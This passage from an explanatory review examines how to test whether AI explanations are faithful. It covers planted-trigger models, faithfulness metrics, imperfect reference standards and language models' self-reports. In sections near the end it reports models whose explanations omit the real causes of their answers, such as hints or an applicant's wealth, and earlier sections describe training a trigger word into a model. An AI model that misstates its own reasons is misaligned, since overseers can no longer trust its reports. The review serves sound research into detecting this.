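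Two features of the networks complicate this result. Their gradients were very small, which may have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. This is possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every check. Setting unmatched parts to zero also sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues note that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test. The circuit is therefore known with certainty only for the kind of intervention used in training.

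### Language models trained on a known basis

Researchers cannot write a large language model by hand, but they can train an existing one to respond in a known way. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so an explanation of that reply should credit the trigger word. Of their two versions, one responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its ability on other tasks. Deleting words one at a time gave the trigger word all of the credit in the more reliable version, but only 8% in the other. Sampled Shapley values gave it 67% and 6%. The less reliable version is more like an ordinary language model, but its replies may also have depended on other words, so its low figures are harder to interpret.

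In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted a more complex cause, numerical weights for making choices. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height.
2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
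3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the weights the models were actually using.
4. They asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not seen the choices.

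| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models did not fully adopt the planted weights, so comparing their reports with the weights they actually used was the right choice. But those weights are estimates from 50 choices each, and errors in them probably lower the correlations. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every reported weight would not change it.

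The models' reports of the weights were moderately accurate, which is what matters for testing faithfulness. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models produced these reports by introspection. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to describe the weights correctly.

### Same answer, different reasons

Test cases with a known cause can also be used to test faithfulness metrics. A metric's diagnosticity is how often it scores the faithful explanation of a pair above the unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues introduced this measure for attributions in 2022, using random numbers as the unfaithful explanation. Random words would not work as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create two edited versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. Each version comes with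 an explanation that fits its own edit. A good metric should give a higher score to the explanation that fits the version under test.

If $\bar M$ is that version, $\bar\varepsilon$ its own explanation and $\tilde\varepsilon$ the other version's, the diagnosticity of a metric $\mathcal F$ is

$$D(\mathcal F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar\varepsilon,\,\tilde\varepsilon)\in Z} \mathbb 1\big[\mathcal F_{\bar M}(\bar\varepsilon) > \mathcal F_{\bar M}(\tilde\varepsilon)\big]$$

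where $Z$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. There are four tasks:

| Task | Example question | Shared answer | The two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No | She is a researcher, or she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | France | Both are cities in those countries, or both are the capitals |
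| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | 2 | Grape and kiwifruit, or countertop and kiwifruit |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Yes | Khan had seven children, or he had eleven |

In the main experiments, each edit adds a "new fact" at the start of the prompt, and the explanations are texts prepared to match the edits. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the metrics (early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes and paraphrasing) alter a chain of thought and measure the effect on the answer. Simulatability and counterfactual edits apply to explanations given after the answer, and CC-SHAP applies to both kinds. The table gives Qwen's score first, then Gemma's.

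| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
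| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.50, the score expected from picking an explanation at random. No metric beat 0.50 by a statistically significant margin in every measurement. Paraphrasing came closest, beating it significantly in five of eight. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning, but that task has only 200 questions, so a small real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

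### Why some scores are near zero

A score of 0.000 probably results from ties, not from a metric that always ranks the wrong explanation higher. Simulatability and counterfactual edits, as used here, effectively give yes-or-no verdicts, and two explanations often get the same verdict. The formula counts a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as a failure. A yes-or-no metric succeeds only when the faithful explanation gets a yes and the other gets a no. With random verdicts that happens at most 25% of the time, so the baseline for such metrics should be no higher than 0.25, rather than 0.50.

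The four metrics that alter a chain of thought provide evidence for this, because Zaman and Srivastava tested each in two versions. The yes-or-no version records whether the answer changed, and the continuous version records how much the model's confidence changed. For Qwen on fact-checking, the scores were:

| Metric | Yes-or-no | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 |
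| Adding mistakes | 0.074 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.561 |

With continuous scores, the filler-tokens test ranked the wrong explanation above the right one at most 17.6% of the time. Such errors therefore probably don't explain most of the 99.2% of pairs that the yes-or-no version failed.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. This is true by their formula, but some of the improvement comes only from removing ties. The score for adding mistakes rose from 0.074 to 0.493, which is still no better than guessing. They did not test continuous versions of simulatability or counterfactual edits, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well those two ideas could work.

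### When an edit does not take

The scores mean little unless the edits changed the models' reasons as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how likely each of the two explanations was under each model. If an edit worked, the matching explanation should be more likely. This was true of nearly all pairs in fact-checking but fewer than half in the analogy task. If the supposedly faithful explanation is often the wrong one, it is unclear whether CC-SHAP's analogy scores of 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen show success or failure.

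The check is imperfect too. "The capital of France is Paris" is such a common sentence that a model might still assign it a high probability after a successful edit. A model can also assign a high probability to a new fact without using that fact to answer questions. The object-counting questions offer two options, so a model that guessed without using the new fact would still give the expected answer half the time.

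Researchers can also train a model on a false fact instead of putting the fact in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply language models believe implanted facts, points out that a highly intelligent model might then notice that the fact resembles synthetic training data and become suspicious of it.

The choice of method also affects the results. Here are two metrics' scores for Qwen on fact-checking under different conditions:

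| Condition | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.824 | 0.561 |
| Edit made in the model's weights | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| Version of Qwen trained to follow instructions | 0.299 | 0.509 |

The best fact-checking score in the main experiment disappears in every other condition. Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless report strong agreement between conditions, with correlations on this task of 0.91 between the two ways of editing and 0.90 between prepared and model-written explanations. These correlations depend on two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score near zero in every condition. Without them, both correlations are about −0.4. The finding that no metric is reliable holds up well across conditions, but the ranking of the metrics does not.

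### From built cases to ordinary models

Several of these researchers argue that a method that fails on a simple, known model should not be trusted on a complex one. Carmichael and Scheirer say this of additive models, and Gupta and colleagues call their networks a worst-case test. One such failure is enough to refute a claim that a method is faithful for every model. It is weaker evidence about a particular model, because the failure carries over only if its cause is also present there. Lee and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the feature's value had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR network but only 0.066 on the trained ones. Gradient methods also did worse on the hand-built network in which one feature cancels another. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

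A method's success on these tests is even harder to generalize. Zhang and colleagues say that passing their test does not show that a method is faithful in general. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from networks built with Tracr may not apply to naturally trained ones.

Plunkett and colleagues offer some direct evidence of transfer. They tested whether training on planted weights also improved reports about choices for 100 new decision-makers, where the models relied on preferences nobody had planted. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, but the new task again involved weighing five attributes of two options, so the result does not show that the models could report other kinds of reasons.

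A lender could reduce the gap by planting a cause in its own system. Following Zhou and colleagues, it could add an invented column to its past applications, assign outcomes so that only this column predicts them, and train a copy of its model on the result. An explanation method that missed the column would be a poor choice for writing denial notices, but a method that found it would have passed only an easy test, because a single decisive column is simpler to detect than two missed payments that can stand in for each other. The lender could make the test harder by planting two columns, either of which is enough for a denial.

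## Scoring a test against a reference that may be wrong

When a faithfulness metric scores poorly, either the metric or the labels used to score it may be wrong. In Zaman and Srivastava's analogy task, for example, fewer than half of the supposedly faithful explanations passed a check on whether the edits had worked. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is sometimes wrong, and they have worked out how much this can distort the results.

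Two numbers, sensitivity and specificity, describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no test. For a medical test, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For a metric that passes or fails explanations, sensitivity is the share of faithful explanations that pass, and specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that fail.

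### How reference errors lower a score

Suppose a lender has 1,000 explanations of loan denials, half of them faithful. A metric judges 90% of each kind correctly, and the reference standard is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the metric is no more likely to be wrong about an explanation when the reference is also wrong.

| | Explanations | Labelled faithful by the reference | Of those, passed by the metric |
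|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| Unfaithful | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 370 |

The metric's apparent sensitivity is 370/500, or 0.74, although its true sensitivity is 0.90. It correctly fails 90 unfaithful explanations that the reference had labelled faithful, and each of these counts against it. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula. In the notation used here, it is

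$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\,Se_R\,Se_M + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp_M)}{\pi\,Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of explanations that are faithful, $Se$ and $Sp$ are sensitivity and specificity, and $R$ and $M$ stand for the reference and the metric.

The result depends on $\pi$. If only 100 of the 1,000 explanations were faithful, the reference would label 260 as faithful, 180 of them wrongly, and the metric would pass 90 of the 260. Its apparent sensitivity would be 0.35, though neither the metric nor the reference had changed.

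A researcher who knows the reference's error rates can reverse the calculation and recover the 0.90. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review, found seven correction methods of this kind. But the correction is only as accurate as the assumed error rates. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.80. If the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the test's corrected figures are 0.91 and 0.86. If the reference's figures are instead 0.75 and 0.90, the test's corrected figures are 0.85 and 1.00.

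### Shared errors

Suppose a second metric makes exactly the same errors as the reference. It agrees with the reference about all 1,000 explanations, so it appears perfect, although it is right only 80% of the time. A lender that trusted the reference would choose this metric over the better one, which scored 0.74 against the reference.

In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) found in simulations that independent reference errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors can make it look better. One simulation used a classifier no better than a coin toss and a reference that was wrong 30% of the time. If the classifier is also wrong whenever the reference is, the two agree 80% of the time, because they are both right in 50% of cases and both wrong in 30%.

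For the metric that shares all of the reference's errors, the correction would return a sensitivity of 1.33, which is impossible, so the problem would be obvious. Partial sharing is harder to notice. Suppose a metric is right 80% of the time, and it and the reference are both wrong on about 7% of explanations, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors. Its apparent sensitivity would also be 0.74, and the correction would wrongly return 0.90. Without assuming independence, the lender could conclude only that a metric with 74% agreement with a reference that is right 80% of the time is itself right between 54% and 94% of the time. One of the methods in the review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value.

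A reference can be accurate without being independent of the test. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes these two properties from a third, whether the label describes the condition the test is meant to detect. If experts mark dark areas on the same X-ray that the AI examines, their marks are a suitable reference for finding dark areas but not for diagnosing the disease. Similarly, deleting words is a suitable reference for a metric that predicts the effects of deletion, but agreement between the two is misleading if presented as proof of faithfulness in general.

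### Wrong labels in paired comparisons

Wrong labels also distort diagnosticity, the measure for paired comparisons that *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced. Call a metric's true diagnosticity $D$, and suppose that a share $q$ of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round. The metric agrees with the label either when both are right, which has probability $(1-q)D$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $q(1-D)$. The observed diagnosticity is therefore

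$$D_{\text{obs}} = (1-q)D + q(1-D) = \tfrac12 + (1-2q)\left(D - \tfrac12\right)$$

This assumes that there are no ties and that the metric's errors are independent of the label errors.

| Share of wrong labels | Observed, if D = 0.9 | Observed, if D = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Wrong labels pull every metric's score towards 0.5. When half the labels are wrong, every metric scores 0.5 however good it is, and more data will not help. If more than half are wrong, better metrics score lower than worse ones.

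Under the formula, every metric should have scored about 0.5 on the analogy task if about half of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 for Gemma, so either the share of wrong labels was far from half, or the metric tended to be wrong about the same pairs as the labels.

### Estimating accuracy when no test is trusted

For explanations, the reference's error rates are usually unknown. A latent class model estimates the error rates of several imperfect tests at once from the pattern of their results. The "latent class" is the hidden truth about each case, such as whether an explanation is faithful. For three metrics, the model gives the probability that all three pass an explanation as

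$$P(\text{all pass}) = \pi\,Se_1\,Se_2\,Se_3 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-Sp_3)$$

Multiplying the probabilities like this requires conditional independence. Among faithful explanations, one metric's result must give no information about another's, and the same must hold among unfaithful ones.

Similar equations cover the other seven patterns of passes and fails. The seven unknowns are $\pi$ and each metric's sensitivity and specificity. The eight patterns provide seven independent observations, because their frequencies add up to 1. Two metrics would provide three observations, too few for the five unknowns.

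*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without a perfect reference if researchers apply both tests to two groups with different rates of disease. Each test must have the same error rates in both groups. In general, $R$ tests in $S$ groups have $2R + S$ unknowns and $(2^R - 1)S$ independent observed frequencies.

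| Tests | Groups | Unknowns | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. Other researchers had tried both tests on 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis and found that Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these results, although the comparison does not check the false positives. The agreement is a little surprising, since two skin tests seem likely to share errors. Hui and Walter gave an X-ray and a blood test as their example of tests with unrelated bases.

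The equations have a second solution, in which the sick and healthy labels are swapped and each test is usually wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. Researchers evaluating explanations would have to make the same assumption about at least one metric, and also assume that the hidden class is faithfulness rather than something else that affects all the metrics.

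### What happens when metrics share errors

There seems to be no published latent class analysis of faithfulness metrics, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose the lender applies three metrics to its 1,000 explanations. The first two are right 80% of the time and make identical errors, perhaps because they delete the same features. The third is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs.

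| First two metrics | Third metric | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 370 |
| Pass | Fail | 130 |
| Fail | Pass | 130 |
| Fail | Fail | 370 |

A latent class model that assumes independence fits these counts exactly. Its only solution, apart from the same one with the two classes swapped, is that the first two metrics are perfect and the third is right 74% of the time. The best metric therefore looks the worst, and checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

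Less extreme sharing has similar effects. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two observers with dependent errors appear more accurate than they are, while a third appears less accurate. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four related blood tests and one independent test, a bacterial culture. When the blood tests' results were correlated among infected people and the model ignored this, the 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8.3% of the time. A model that allowed for the correlation raised this to 96.9%. Treating the culture as perfect produced intervals that never contained the true value, so even a flawed latent class model may be better than wrongly assuming that a reference is perfect.

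Independence is hard to test. With three metrics, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven observations and leaves none to check the assumption, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out for labels produced by AI. Researchers also cannot add every possible dependence to the model, because each pair of tests adds two unknowns, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes, and the total would be 13 unknowns for seven observations. A fourth metric would leave some observations for checking, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about dependence all fitted well and gave different error rates.

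### Why faithfulness metrics probably share errors

Keddie and colleagues warn that tests based on the same mechanism are unlikely to be independent. Many faithfulness metrics share a mechanism. For example, comprehensiveness and the deletion curve both remove the top-ranked features, so if the model reacts strangely to the altered input, both can wrongly pass the same explanation.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a network to classify small photographs and produced heat maps with four explanation methods and, as a baseline, a simple edge detector. They scored the maps with the area over the perturbation curve, which alters either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with a version of faithfulness correlation, which changes one pixel at a time. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated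 across 10,000 images, as a range over the five kinds of map.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Most relevant first: random colours and average colour as replacements | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and faithfulness correlation | 0.00 to 0.34 |

The first row has the most consistent correlations, which Tomsett and colleagues expected because both versions change the same pixels. Two accurate metrics would also agree, so this does not prove that the two versions share errors. The second row is more informative. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a small fall in confidence is good, so a positive correlation means that maps that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other, unless the researchers reversed the scale, which they do not mention. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence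 easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. That would affect both scores regardless of how faithful the map was.

Using two groups of explanations, as Hui and Walter did with patients, would not avoid the problem, because a metric's error rate can depend on the explanation method. The edge detector ignores the network, so its maps can be faithful only by chance. It was still among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first, though it did poorly on faithfulness correlation.

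Metrics with different mechanisms could still have dependent results. Grossly unfaithful explanations are probably easier for every metric to reject, just as severe cases of a disease are easier for every test to detect. Very different metrics may also test different claims about the model, and then there is no single hidden truth for them to estimate. Researchers would need metrics that test the same claim in unrelated ways, which may be hard to find.

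### Consistency without a reference

Researchers can check a metric's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are, without knowing the truth. The same is not true of its validity, meaning whether it measures what it should. Tomsett and colleagues point out that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a metric that counted the words in an explanation would be perfectly reliable but would not measure faithfulness.

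Tomsett and colleagues checked whether each metric ranked the explanation methods in the same order from image to image. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the highest result was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The metrics may not be the only cause of the low figure, since different methods could be best for different images. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its next heat map will be faithful. The study covered only one network, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

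*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a more systematic check. It makes small changes to an image or a network that don't change the predicted class, and a good metric's scores should hardly move. It then makes large changes that alter the prediction, and the scores should get worse. The table compares two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pixel flipping is a kind of deletion curve. Each range covers two results, one from changing the images and one from changing the network.

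| Check (1 is best) | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after small changes | 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Same ranking of methods after small changes | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Different scores after large changes | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Worse scores after large changes | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Overall average | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness correlation did very badly on the second check. The experiment ranked three explanation methods, and two random rankings would put a given method in the same place a third of the time, so chance would produce a score of 0.33.

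Hedström and colleagues note that none of their ten metrics had a perfect overall score, but their scoring makes a perfect score almost impossible. The first check averages p-values, which average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. A metric affected only by random noise would therefore get about 0.5 on that check and at most about 0.88 overall. The last check is also debatable when the network is changed, because an explanation can accurately describe a scrambled network.

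Recent work has not settled which metrics to trust. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study's conclusion that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and add that even a reliable metric may measure the wrong requirement. Sun describes validating faithfulness tests as an open problem. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree.

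Diversity among the metrics matters more than their number. If the lender took a majority vote of the three metrics in the illustration, the two with identical errors would always determine the result, which would be right 80% of the time. If all three had independent errors, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

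## Whether language models report their own reasons accurately

Suppose the lender has a language model decide the applications, and the model adds, "I denied the loan because of the missed payments." A self-explanation like this is easy to get, but the model learned to write explanations largely from text written by people, so it could have produced this sentence whatever caused the denial.

### Explanations before and after the answer

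An explanation written after the answer describes a computation that has already finished, so it cannot have caused the answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer and is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it may be part of the cause. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects how the model decided.

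A chain of thought can influence a model's decision without describing everything that caused it. Suppose the chain of thought for a loan decision mentions only the missed payments, but the applicant's postcode also influenced the decision. Deleting the text might change the decision, which would show that the text was a cause, even though it omits the postcode. A chain of thought can also describe a decision perfectly when the model would have decided the same way without writing it.

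### Inserting a hint

Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought in 2023 by planting a cause in the question. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "the suggested answer is A".
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) tested two models on difficult science questions with hints. In the cases where the answer changed, four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

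A hint test can prove that an explanation omitted a cause, but not that an explanation is complete, because a model may mention the hint but omit another cause. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, and so should not be expected to mention it. That would be a good reason not to call the omission dishonest, but the explanation would still be inaccurate.

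The test also needs models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models stop following hints as they improve, which leaves few changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Altering the written reasoning

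Lanham and colleagues proposed four tests in 2023 that change the chain of thought instead of the question.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off partway | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and let the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | The answer changes |
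| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |

An accurate explanation can fail the first three tests if the model can produce the answer from the question alone. Deleting the written reasoning then has no effect on the answer, which is another case of overdetermination.

A model that ignores all changes gets extreme scores. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on 11 open models, including GPT-2, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 0% of GPT-2's explanations passed the first three tests, but 100% passed the paraphrasing and hint tests. Results also varied widely between tests for other models. On the same task, the share of the smaller LLaMA 2 model's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%.

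### Removing a step from the model's parameters

In 2025, Tutek and colleagues introduced a test that changes the model itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the chain of thought into steps.
2. Adjust a copy of the model so that it "unlearns" the knowledge behind one step.
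3. Ask the copy the original question and see whether its answer changes.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each of the other steps.

In the original version, the reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues instead score it from 0 to 1, using the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned.

This test examines what the model knows rather than what it has just written, but it covers only knowledge that appears in the text. If the model relied on a postcode that the reasoning never mentions, the test would not check for it. Sun and colleagues do not recommend the test for mathematics or code, because making a model unlearn a number or a plus sign could disrupt unrelated calculations.

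### Changing a concept in the question

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares what affects a model's answers with what its explanations mention. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender.

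To measure this, they treat each piece of information in a question as a concept, such as the candidates' genders. The causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the concept's current value, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternatives, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value changed, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change leaves those probabilities the same and grows as they move apart. For the nursing question, with the swap as the only alternative, it is

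$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The explanation-implied effect is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and altered questions. It is 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question, so it is high if explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter.

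GPT-4o identified the concepts, rewrote the questions and judged what the explanations implied. Each model answered each question 50 times. One set of questions was designed to reveal social bias, and the other came from medical licensing exams. Because each set had only 30 questions, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions. The table gives the average faithfulness with 90% intervals.

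| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scores highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the ranking. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

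| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, the detail that most affected its answers. They always cited the men's tasks, which had little effect. When the researchers removed the details about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The models had apparently declined to choose partly because the question mentioned wealth, but they gave ambiguity as the reason. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages potentially harmful answers.

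GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness on this question, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. A correlation can be high when an explanation identifies the main cause but omits the second. If the omitted cause is a bias, the average score is a poor guide to whether the explanations are safe to rely on.

A medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

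Changing one concept at a time, like removing one loan factor at a time, would show no effect for either credit bureau's report, so an explanation that cited both would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together. The rewritten questions can also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

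### The self-consistency argument

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these do not measure faithfulness at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation describes the internal process that produced the answer.
2. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other after changes to its input.
3. A model could produce answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree.
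4. Therefore, agreement shows only that the model is self-consistent, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also propose a measure that looks at how the model uses its input, called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to work out how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to each word of the explanation. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution of input word $j$, its share is

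$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

The shares are averages over all the words the model produced, calculated separately for the answer and the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, which is 1 if they are proportional and can fall to −1. If A, B and C have shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the lender's decision, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in its explanation, the CC-SHAP score is about 0.80.

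CC-SHAP does not require anyone to edit the input or interpret the explanation, but it therefore does not take the explanation's meaning into account. The explanation "The card balances played no part in this decision" might depend heavily on the words about card balances. If the decision also depended heavily on them, the explanation would get a high score despite being false. If the decision did not depend on them, the explanation would be true but might get a low score. Parcalabescu and Frank's assumption that similar contributions are at least necessary for faithfulness is therefore doubtful. They claim only that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's inner workings than the other tests, not that it measures faithfulness.

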